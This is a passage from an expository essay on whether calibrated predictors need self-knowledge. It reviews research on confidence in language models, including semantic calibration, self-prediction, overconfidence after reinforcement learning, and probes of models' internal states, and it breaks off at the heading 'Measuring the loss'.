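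Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a form of calibration. If the price is close to 80 cents infinitely often in a suitable series of statements, and the share of true statements among those converges, it converges to about 80%. The requirement that the share converge is necessary. In one of their examples, a single unpredictable digit of π determines the truth of ten statements in a row, the next digit determines the next hundred, the one after that the next thousand, and so on. The right price for each statement is 50 cents. But after a long run of true statements, a forecaster who always said 50% would look badly miscalibrated, and after the next long run of false ones might look just as miscalibrated in the other direction.

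These general theorems require no statement about the procedure itself. They hold even when the formal language is too weak to describe computer programs, and so cannot describe the procedure's own probabilities. The procedure uses its past prices because they determine what the traders have won and lost. Like the forecaster with ten counters, it needs a record of past forecasts but no self-model.

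In a richer language, the procedure comes to give accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities. If a statement is true only when the procedure gives it less than 80%, its price approaches 80% so closely that no trader can tell which side of 80% it will fall on. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning. Both this trust and the calibration follow from the rule that no trader can exploit the prices, so the calibration does not depend on the trust.

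Logical induction has one large weakness as an answer to the argument from limited computation. Its guarantees concern the long run, and no computable formula can give an upper limit on how long the price of a provable statement will take to approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It also doesn't decide which questions to spend more time on. A predictor with a fixed time budget would have to decide that, and an estimate of what it could work out in another hour might well help. Better choices would improve its resolution, which calibration doesn't require.

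### Noticing a mistake after making it

People often realise they have pressed the wrong button as soon as they press it, without being told. The third argument is that first-order uncertainty cannot explain this. If the same evidence determines both a person's answer and their confidence in it, the chosen answer will always look at least as good as the alternative. To conclude that the answer is probably wrong, the person needs a separate evaluation of it.

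Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compared three mathematical models of someone judging whether a pattern moves left or right. In the first-order model, the person gets one noisy signal, answers "right" if it is positive and "left" if it is negative, and uses the same signal for confidence. Suppose that the signal averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The person will be right 84% of the time. A signal of x gives a probability of rightward motion of

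1/(1 + e^(−2x))

The person answers "right" with 73% confidence at x = 0.5 and "left" with the same confidence at x = −0.5. Confidence in the chosen answer can never be below 50%.

The postdecisional model adds evidence that arrives after the answer. If the first signal is 0.5 and a second, equally noisy one is −1.5, their sum is −1. The formula then gives a 12% chance that the motion was rightward, so the person realises that "right" was probably a mistake. To realise this, the person needs only more evidence about the pattern. The review *Metacognition* describes a similar division in earlier research between models that equate confidence with the evidence for a choice and models that emphasise processing after the decision.

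The second-order model contains a reliability estimate. One signal determines the answer, and the part of the system that judges the answer uses a different signal. It has no direct access to the first signal, so it infers the probability that the answer is correct from its own signal, the answer itself and its estimates of how noisy the two signals are. For example, suppose the answer is "right", the judging part initially assigns that answer an 84% chance of being correct, and the noise in the two signals is independent. If its own signal is neutral, its confidence stays at 84%. If its signal is seven times as probable under leftward motion as under rightward motion, the odds of 84 to 16 shrink to 12 to 16, and its confidence falls to 43%.

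In this model a person's own answer is evidence, so confidence judgements should be better after answering than before. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence separated right from wrong decisions better when they gave it after deciding than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people were better at judging their decisions when they had information about their own action. Fleming and Daw do not claim that all confidence works this way. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' scores for possible answers behave much like a first-order signal in simple tasks, though the confidence that models state in words may involve a second stage.

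None of this makes the first-order model miscalibrated. If the formula uses the right noise level, 73% of the answers given with 73% confidence are correct. A defender of the third view could call that noise level self-knowledge, but it only fixes the number 2 in the formula, and training on past outcomes could set that number like any other.

The other two models have better resolution because they use more information to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They matter most when someone has to commit to an answer and then judge it. A predictor that only reports probabilities could use the later evidence to change its forecast from 73% for "right" to 88% for "left", and there would be no mistake to detect because it never committed to an answer.

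The second evaluation can also come from outside the predictor. Fleming and Daw describe their second-order calculation as equivalent to judging another person's performance, and they introduce it with an example in which one person answers and another rates the answer. An internal evaluator can also cause miscalibration if its estimate of the system's competence is wrong. In one set of simulations, Fleming and Daw kept the noise in the signals fixed and changed only the system's beliefs about that noise. Some of these beliefs made the system overconfident and others underconfident.

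### Fair coins and unknown facts

A forecast of 50% can reflect a fair coin or ignorance. With the bag of coins, a second forecast was enough to tell these apart, and the same approach works for facts. A predictor that has no idea which of two little-known towns is further north might give a 50% chance to the claim that the first one is. If half of such claims are true, this forecast is as well calibrated as 50% for a fair coin, but looking at a map would improve it.

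Johnson and colleagues measure such ignorance by training a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, for example from two experts, and letting it see the first answer before it predicts the second. They call this cheating. A student who already knows the material gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's paper. Similarly, the more the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the less the model knew.

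Let p(y) be the model's probability for an answer y, and p(y | y) its probability that the second expert will give that answer when the first one has. The measure is

V = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

If the model is calibrated on pairs, V is the average squared distance between its forecast and the true probabilities of the cases it cannot tell apart. Suppose a coin has either a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, and both kinds are equally common. The model's first forecast is 50%. The probability of two heads in a row is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, so after one head the model's forecast for the next toss is 0.41/0.5 = 82%. This gives V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The square root of V is 0.4, which is the distance between the 50% forecast and each kind of coin's true chance of heads.

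| Reason for a forecast of 50% | Forecast after seeing one "heads" or "yes" | V | Typical distance from the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Coin with a 90% or 10% chance of heads | 82% | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Fact that both experts know and the model doesn't | 100% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Once the model is trained, the method needs no experts. The user takes an answer the model has produced, presents it to the model as the first expert's, and reads the model's probability that the second expert would agree. The method would fail if the model represented the answer as its own. The model's own guess about the towns contains no new information, so a model that represented it that way would not change its forecast, and V would be zero.

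Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small images that different people label differently. It gave well-calibrated estimates of how far the model's predictions were from the true distribution of labels, and it did better than a range of existing methods. In artificial tasks involving language and navigation, it reliably detected false statements and unsafe moves, although the training data contained no examples of either.

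V measures the distance from what experts would answer, which may not be the truth. If all experts share a misconception and the model has learned it, V will be zero even though the answer is wrong. The model also has to learn from pairs of answers, so the method doesn't work for questions that will have only one result, such as who will win next year's election.

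## Whether calibrated language models must predict their own answers

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and engineers train it to lower its log loss on a huge collection of text. The general link between proper losses and calibration suggests that its next-token probabilities should be calibrated. But nobody trains it to give the right probability to a whole answer, which it could phrase in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that many models are calibrated about whole answers anyway. Their explanation relies on the model being able to predict which answer it will give, which seems to bring a kind of self-model back into the first view.

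### Fifty answers to one question

If someone asks for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of any one wording is not the probability of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure *semantic confidence*:

1. Have the model answer the same question 50 times, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities.
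2. Group the answers by meaning. For questions about facts, a second language model does this.
3. Take the share of the largest group.

If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 70%. Calibration here means that the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions with 70% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level.

The 70% comes from people counting the model's answers and never appears in the model's output. It describes how the model spreads its probability over possible answers, so it is first-order uncertainty. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points if the true share is 70%.

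### Correcting an answer word by word

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a group of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 9/14, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would reduce the confidence to 60% and lower the model's log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues to such corrections, in which the factor depends only on the semantic confidence. They showed that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its expected log loss.

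A language model cannot adjust whole answers directly, because it only outputs probabilities for the next token. It has to spread the correction over the tokens. For each possible next word, let g be the chance that the finished answer will be "Paris" if the model writes that word. The correction multiplies the word's probability by 1 − g + 0.64g and then rescales. For example, the first word of the answer might change like this:

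| First word | Original probability | Chance that the answer will be "Paris" (g) | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% | 100% | 34% |
| "The" | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| "Rome" | 10% | 0% | 13% |

"The" becomes slightly more probable because answers that start with it are less likely than average to give "Paris" as the answer. If the model applies the same rule to every later word, "Paris" has an overall probability of 60%.

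To make this correction, the model needs the values of g before it writes anything. These values are self-predictions, or estimates of which answer the model will produce. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model with these estimates needs only a small extra calculation to correct its next-token probabilities. An exact correction also requires the information in the estimates, because g can be calculated from the old and new probabilities, the factor and the semantic confidence.

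The rest of the explanation relies on Błasiok and colleagues' conjecture that training finds easy improvements. If a model can easily predict its own answers, then correcting its semantic confidence is also easy, and training should already have done it. If it can't, errors in its confidence may remain. This leads to three predictions. Base models, which have had only this basic training, should be calibrated when they answer directly. Later training with a different objective may break the calibration. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering, may also break it, because on a hard problem the model usually can't predict which answer the steps will lead to.

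### Over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and a few others. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Two of the four question sets covered mathematics, one at grade-school level and one mostly at competition level. The other two covered facts, and one of them consisted of questions that were hard for earlier models. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after a chain of reasoning.

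Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in either a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated. Their calibration did not depend on size, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Many models trained further to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest comparison involved three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example answers with the same log loss. A third version, also trained on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one in each pair, was much worse calibrated. That training objective is not a proper loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration.

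Base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated in mathematics because they were underconfident, though they were calibrated when they answered the same problems immediately. On a grade-school problem, the most common answer might appear in only 30 of 50 attempts and still almost always be right. The resulting 60% is about right as the chance that a randomly chosen attempt is correct, but it is too low for the most common answer. The model could still lower its loss by giving that answer more probability, so training does seem to have missed an improvement.

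### An adapter that predicts the answer

Nakkiran and colleagues measured self-prediction itself, which none of these comparisons does. They added a small adapter, a set of extra trainable numbers, to a base model. They trained it to go straight from a question to the short answers that the original model gave in its 50 attempts, skipping any reasoning the original model did first. This training needed no correct answers, because the adapter only had to match the original model's answers, including the wrong ones.

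The test covered five Qwen2.5 models and three answer styles on the grade-school problems, which gave 15 cases. Models were well calibrated where the adapter came close to their own spread of answers, and less well calibrated where it did badly.

This supports the explanation only weakly. Five of the 15 cases used chain-of-thought reasoning, and these were among the cases with poor self-prediction and poor calibration. But answers with reasoning also differ from direct answers in length and accuracy, and either difference might affect calibration. The most informative case may be the smallest model writing full sentences, because its answers were hard to predict and its calibration was poor even though it did no step-by-step reasoning. However, this is only one case, from one family of models on one set of problems.

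It is also uncertain whether reasoning always makes the final answer unpredictable. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trains simple classifiers, called probes, to read the coming answer from a model's internal states while it reasons. In some examples, the probe's accuracy jumps partway through the reasoning, as one would expect if the answer were not settled at the start. But on an easy question, the model may have settled on an answer before it writes the first step, in which case a chain of thought would not prevent self-prediction.

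### Rewarding correct answers

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. This rewards overconfidence. Suppose that on some group of questions, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model cannot tell which questions are which. Log loss is lowest if the model gives A on 60% of its attempts. But if it gives A with probability s, the chance of a reward is

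0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

This is highest when s is 1. The model then gives A every time, so its semantic confidence is 100% and it is right 60% of the time.

The ability to predict its own answers does not make a model calibrated unless training also rewards it for the right probabilities. A model that always answers A is perfectly predictable, and an adapter could learn its answers immediately, but the model is overconfident by 40 points.

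Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that this kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88% to over 98%. A version of the expected calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also proved that if a model is overconfident, but more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, changes that improve its accuracy tend to worsen its calibration. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss of calibration, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that models trained this way have to learn calibration separately.

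One way to do that is to add a proper loss to the reward. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state one probability before reasoning and another after answering. They scored the first by its squared distance from the model's success rate across its attempts at that problem, and the second by its squared distance from 1 if the answer was right and from 0 if it was wrong. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this gave an expected calibration error on one set of mathematics problems 52.5% lower than the best method that used a single probability. The stated probabilities are the predictor's own estimates of its reliability. Training a model to produce them requires correct answers, unlike training an adapter to predict what the model will write.

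Training can also produce a model that can judge its work only after doing it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model in different ways. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few possible next tokens. Before reasoning, the copy trained with reinforcement learning had higher confidence on a solved problem than on an unsolved one only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. After reasoning, its confidence was useful. A vote among only the most confident tenth of its attempts was 62.8% accurate, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. These figures measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not calibration.

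### Evidence that reasoning models stay calibrated

The main evidence against the third prediction comes from a larger study of long answers. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. They asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that agreed as the measure of confidence. This measure was well calibrated even for instruction-trained and reasoning models that wrote long chains of reasoning. Probabilities stated in words and confidence scores computed from token probabilities were both unreliable.

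This conflicts with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, but the methods differ. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong, and that judgment may be easier to predict than the numerical result of a calculation. They also measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which could be perfect even if every confidence were ten percentage points too low. However, they inspected the calibration plots too and included arithmetic problems with open answers, so these differences probably don't fully explain the conflict.

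The result is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration under some conditions but does not rule it out under others. But if calibration is common in models that reason at length, it is harder to argue that self-prediction produces it. Müller and colleagues did not measure self-prediction, so their models may have been able to predict their own answers.

### Whether reflection helps

If a model can't predict its answer before reasoning, it might still correct its confidence by reviewing its reasoning afterwards. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested this with the probabilities models state in words. The models were usually overconfident and often gave wrong answers a confidence above 85%. More reasoning helped when it made answers more accurate. But on a set of hard factual questions, it raised accuracy only slightly, and calibration error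 grew because the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues then gave each model its earlier reasoning in a new session and asked for a new confidence, in some versions with instructions to look for flaws. One model had dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. On review, the model flagged that its reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%. Reviewing improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

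Reflection here resembles an outside check, because the new session kept no memory of the first and the model had only the written reasoning, which any other model could also have read. Treating an answer as its own may even make a model's calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes experiments in which instruction-trained models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

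### Predicting an answer without a "me"

Self-prediction requires much less than estimating reliability. In the "Paris" example, the model must estimate that it will answer "Paris" 70% of the time. It doesn't need to estimate that such answers are right 60% of the time, because that information enters through the loss during training. Similarly, a student may be sure they will write "1815" in an exam but have no idea whether it is correct.

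Predicting the answer also requires no concept of "me". A base model continues text, so its estimate of the chance that a text beginning with this question will go on to name Paris is a prediction about the text. The estimate also predicts the model's own behaviour, but only because the model is writing the text. The adapter learned which answers followed a question, without any instruction to think about itself. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) prompts a model to predict the conclusion of a "future version of yourself", which at least invites it to represent itself.

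Other research supports distinguishing these abilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's success at predicting its own outputs does not demonstrate explicit awareness of its processing. In the tests in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple probe that saw only the encoded input predicted the models' behaviour as well as the models did. Models are also not very good at predicting their behaviour explicitly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.24, even when the models saw the exact test questions. These findings are compatible with the explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues, which requires only that training can use self-predictions inside the model, even if the model cannot report them.

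### What would settle the matter

The steps of the explanation have different kinds of support:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Semantic confidence is calibrated exactly when no correction of it lowers the log loss | Proved |
| A model that can predict its answer at every point can make the correction with a small extra calculation | Proved |
| Training leaves no easy improvements unmade | Conjecture, with proofs of weaker versions |
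| Predicting the answer from the question alone is a good enough test | Simplification, tested in 15 cases |
| A model that cannot predict its answers will be miscalibrated | Not proved, and false in some cases |

A counterexample to the last claim is a model that adds long columns of figures in writing and never makes a mistake. All 50 of its attempts give the same correct total, so it is perfectly calibrated at 100%, yet it may be unable to predict the total before doing the sum. More generally, a model that gets every next-token probability exactly right will be calibrated about whole answers, however hard those answers are to predict. Self-prediction matters for models that still have errors, because it makes those errors easier to remove through training.

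To test whether calibration in real models depends on self-prediction, one could train two copies of the same base model, each on a different set of artificial problems. The two sets would match in the length of their worked solutions, the uncertainty of their answers and how often each answer occurs. In the first set, a visible feature of the question would determine how likely each answer is. In the second, the likelihoods would depend on a calculation that the model can do only step by step in writing. Adapters could confirm that the answers are easy to predict in the first set and hard to predict in the second. If only the first copy became calibrated, that would be good evidence that calibration depends on self-prediction. If both did, that would show that it does not.

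A more direct test would remove the self-prediction from a model that has it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a way to look for self-prediction in yes-or-no questions. The method compares a model's internal states just before it starts to reason, between questions it goes on to answer yes and questions it goes on to answer no. An experimenter could erase the difference between these two sets of states while continuing to train the model on log loss. If the explanation is right, the model's calibration should then get worse, even on questions where its accuracy hasn't changed.

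## Whether a predictor holds information about its errors that outsiders lack

Suppose forecaster C's handwriting is shaky on half of the days when C writes "100%", and C is wrong more often on the shaky days. A clerk who sees only typed copies will publish 90% every time, which is calibrated. A clerk who sees the handwriting can publish a lower figure for the shaky days and a higher one for the rest, as the clerk who recorded the season did. An outside module that misses such signs can therefore still be calibrated, but loses some resolution.

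How much it loses depends on what else the clerk knows. If C's hand shakes only in winter, a calendar gives the same information. The handwriting is privileged information only if outsiders have no other way to learn what it shows. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a strict test that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the insider has to beat every outside method that uses no more computing power than the insider does. Experiments on language models have so far compared the insider with only a few outside methods.

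### Two models judging each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether language models are especially good at predicting their own mistakes. They trained ordinary language models to estimate the probability that a particular model, the target, answers a question correctly. Each of these correctness models learned from about 10,000 of its target's answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with each answer marked right or wrong.

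The main comparison used two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Some copies of each learned to predict whether Llama answers a question correctly, and other copies learned to do the same for Qwen. The copies saw only the question in one version and also saw the model's answer in the other.

| Judge | Judged model | Accuracy, question only | AUC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUC, answer shown |
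|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Given only the question, Llama predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted whether Llama would with 78.2% accuracy. A judge that always predicted success would do about as well, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right. The AUC (area under the curve) is more informative. It is the chance that the judge gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question Llama got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. By this measure, too, Llama and Qwen were almost equally good at judging Llama.

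The AUCs do give slight evidence of self-knowledge. When the models saw only the question, Qwen's AUC was 0.031 higher than Llama's for judging Qwen but only 0.006 higher for judging Llama. If neither model had an advantage in judging itself, Qwen's lead would probably be about the same in both cases. But with around 3,500 test questions, a gap this small between the two leads could be due to chance.

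When the judges saw the answer, the pattern reversed, and Qwen's lead was larger for Llama's answers than for its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the exam right. An outsider may also have an advantage because it is a different model. Qwen can check Llama's answer against its own, but a model that judges its own answer has little to compare it with, because its best guess is usually the answer it gave.

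Another handicap is that models tend to place extra confidence in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received confidence near 0% when presented as a user's, but up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-judgment without training either. Among five small models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model in the group. It judged Mistral-7B with an AUC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral-7B judged itself. Gemma3-4B was worse at judging itself than at judging any of the others.

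### Learning from eight models' records

If a model has no special information about its own mistakes, an outside module can also learn from other models' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues trained a correctness model, based on Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight language models. Each training example included the name of the model that had answered.

For Llama3.1-8B's answers on MMLU, this correctness model had an expected calibration error of 0.023, compared with 0.219 for a baseline that just asked a language model whether the answer was right. Having any record at all accounts for this improvement, because a correctness model trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record had an error of 0.017. Adding the other seven records improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUC from 0.857 to 0.890.

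The same thing happened when Qwen3-8B was the model being judged. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record had an AUC of 0.835, while the copy trained on all eight records had an AUC of 0.867.

Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see what the correctness model relied on. When judging Llama3.1-8B from the question alone, it had an AUC of 0.781. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised this to 0.852, and adding the full wording of the answer raised it to 0.890. The judged model's name mattered much less. A version trained on the question and the letter, without the name, still reached 0.847. The correctness model therefore relied mostly on information about the question and the answer, which would have applied to other models as well.

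This is good evidence that calibrated estimates of a language model's correctness don't require the model to judge itself. It is weaker evidence about what the model's internal states contain, because a judge can fail to use information it has.

Some studies have found that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), most models predicted their own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-prediction after training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other. Even a clear advantage would not settle whether models have information about their errors that outsiders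 lack, because a model can predict what it will answer without being able to predict whether the answer is right.

### Questions on which two models differ

Comparisons like the one between Llama and Qwen may hide privileged information, because language models tend to get the same questions right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

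Suppose that Gemma's internal states perfectly predict whether Gemma will be right, but contain no other information. Someone who used them to predict Llama's success would be correct on the 80 questions in 100 that both models get right or both get wrong, and incorrect on the other 20. This 80% accuracy would make the states appear to contain information about Llama, even though they only track Gemma's success.

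An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), looked at questions of this second kind. It trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, to estimate the chance that they knew the answer to a question. Model A's average estimate was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. However, each model was trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so an outsider with the same record might have learned to make the same distinction.

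Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly. To predict Llama's success, for example, one probe used Llama's own internal states at the end of the question, and an outsider probe used Gemma's states at the end of the same question. They trained both probes on Llama's results on all the training questions. They then compared the probes only on test questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong.

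On the full test sets, reading a model's own states gave no reliable advantage. On the questions where the models differed, it gave an advantage of about 5% in all nine pairings of a model with a factual question set. It gave no advantage in mathematics.

The 5% is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that the probe was correct on 5% more questions. It is the share of the outsider's remaining distance to a perfect AUC that the insider covers:

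(AUC of own-state probe − AUC of best outside probe) / (1 − AUC of best outside probe)

For Gemma on the factual question set TriviaQA, with the larger Qwen3-32B included among the outside models, the difference in AUC was 0.034 and the share was 6.8%. Together these imply that the best outside probe had an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance level, and the own-state probe had an AUC of about 0.53, only slightly better.

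The difference between subjects supports the idea that the extra information is real. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends largely on the problem itself, which is available to any model. The advantage was also close to zero in the early layers of the network and became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through, which is where one would expect it to appear if it came from memory.

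### How much the disagreement test proves

The test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, the predictions based on Gemma's states were wrong on all 20 remaining questions, because the test keeps only questions that one model answers correctly and the other gets wrong. If a probe has learned to use information about Gemma's own success, that information will make its predictions worse on those questions.

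A related objection is that these questions are harder. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt both probes equally, whereas the outside probes declined more. Their reply doesn't remove the disadvantage, which affects only the outside probes. That disadvantage can arise only if a model's states contain information specific to that model, so the result is still evidence for such information. But it exaggerates what an outsider loses on an ordinary mix of questions. On the full factual sets, with Qwen3-32B included, the difference in AUC ranged from −0.014 to +0.021. Users also can't apply the own-state probe only where it helps, because finding the questions on which exactly one model is right requires the correct answers.

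The outside probes were also given only the question, whereas an outsider would usually have the answer too. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, including the full answer in the input raised the AUC of a correctness model trained on Llama3.1-8B's record from 0.735 to 0.857. That gain is several times as large as the advantages Ashuach and colleagues measured, although the answer might also help an own-state probe.

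Outsiders may be able to get some of the information in a model's states without reading them. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and had the model read only those. On TriviaQA, probes of the resulting states kept 75% of their advantage over guessing. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect how familiar the model is with the people and things in the question. An outsider with a long enough record of the model's answers could also learn which topics it knows well.

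Adding Qwen3-32B made the group of outsiders stronger. The insider's advantage remained on two factual question sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but became weaker and less consistent on a third, Mintaka. Larger outsiders might reduce the advantage further.

### Confidence that forms with the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model produces the confidence it states in words, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then a request to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because a language model processes text from left to right, its internal state at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

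That state nevertheless contained a confidence signal that affected what the model reported. When the researchers replaced the state at the line break with the state from a question Gemma was unsure about, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Using the state from another question it was confident about had much less effect. Changing the state at the next token had no such effect.

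The signal contained more than the probabilities Gemma had used to generate its words. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and Gemma's state at the line break explained a further 38%. This result would be expected under Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which a separate process evaluates the answer.

These experiments are good evidence of an internal evaluation, but they don't show that it contains anything an outsider couldn't work out. They explain the model's stated confidence, which may not match its accuracy. The average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.71. The state at the line break also comes from processing a question and an answer that anyone can read, and the study did not have another model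 evaluate them.

Xiao and colleagues did test an outsider on Gemma 3 27B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Their correctness model, based on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, had an AUC of 0.881. The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the prompts and questions differed and the correctness model had learned from Gemma's record. But they aren't evidence that Gemma has the better information.

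Gemma's internal state might contain some information that is harder to get from outside. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma to check its answers and then answer again. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers it changed, its internal state at the line break predicted which changes would succeed with an AUC of 0.614, while stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance. Whether a model can find the right answer on a second attempt depends on what it knows, so predicting this could plausibly draw on privileged information. An outsider with a long record might still predict it equally well, but the study did not test one.

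Checking an answer does not depend on having written it. Gemma was better at spotting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even the most plausible ones, than its own mistakes.

Internal confidence also affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), strengthening a confidence signal inside Gemma made it decline fewer questions, and weakening the signal had the opposite effect. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a pattern in Qwen3-8B's internal states that tracks whether the model will say it has solved a competition problem.

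### Reading the states from outside

Even if a predictor's states contain privileged information, a separate system can be the one that uses it. In *Masked by Consensus*, researchers trained probes to read a language model's states, ran them outside the model and never gave it the results. The evidence that a model's states contain privileged information therefore comes from an outside module.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that it uses when deciding whether to keep a conclusion, and information that is available when it assesses itself. A system can contain information without using it for that decision or having it available for self-assessment. Agolli cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe of a model's states separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of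 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. An outsider with the probe would therefore have known more about the model's errors than the model could report.

A probe can also predict whether an attempt will succeed before the model has answered. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained one on the internal states of a small reasoning model during its first 48 tokens on logic puzzles, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the successful one higher 74% of the time, so it was not just recognising hard puzzles. Kirin found no evidence that the model itself used this information. A fine-tuned language model that read only the text of the attempts did about as well as the probe, so outsiders could get much of the information from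 the text.

Outsiders can probe a model only if they have access to its internal states, which companies that sell the use of their models usually keep private. They also need a record of the model's right and wrong answers to train the probe. Even then, a simple probe may miss information that is stored in a complicated way, and the predictor might still be able to use that information.

### Measuring the loss

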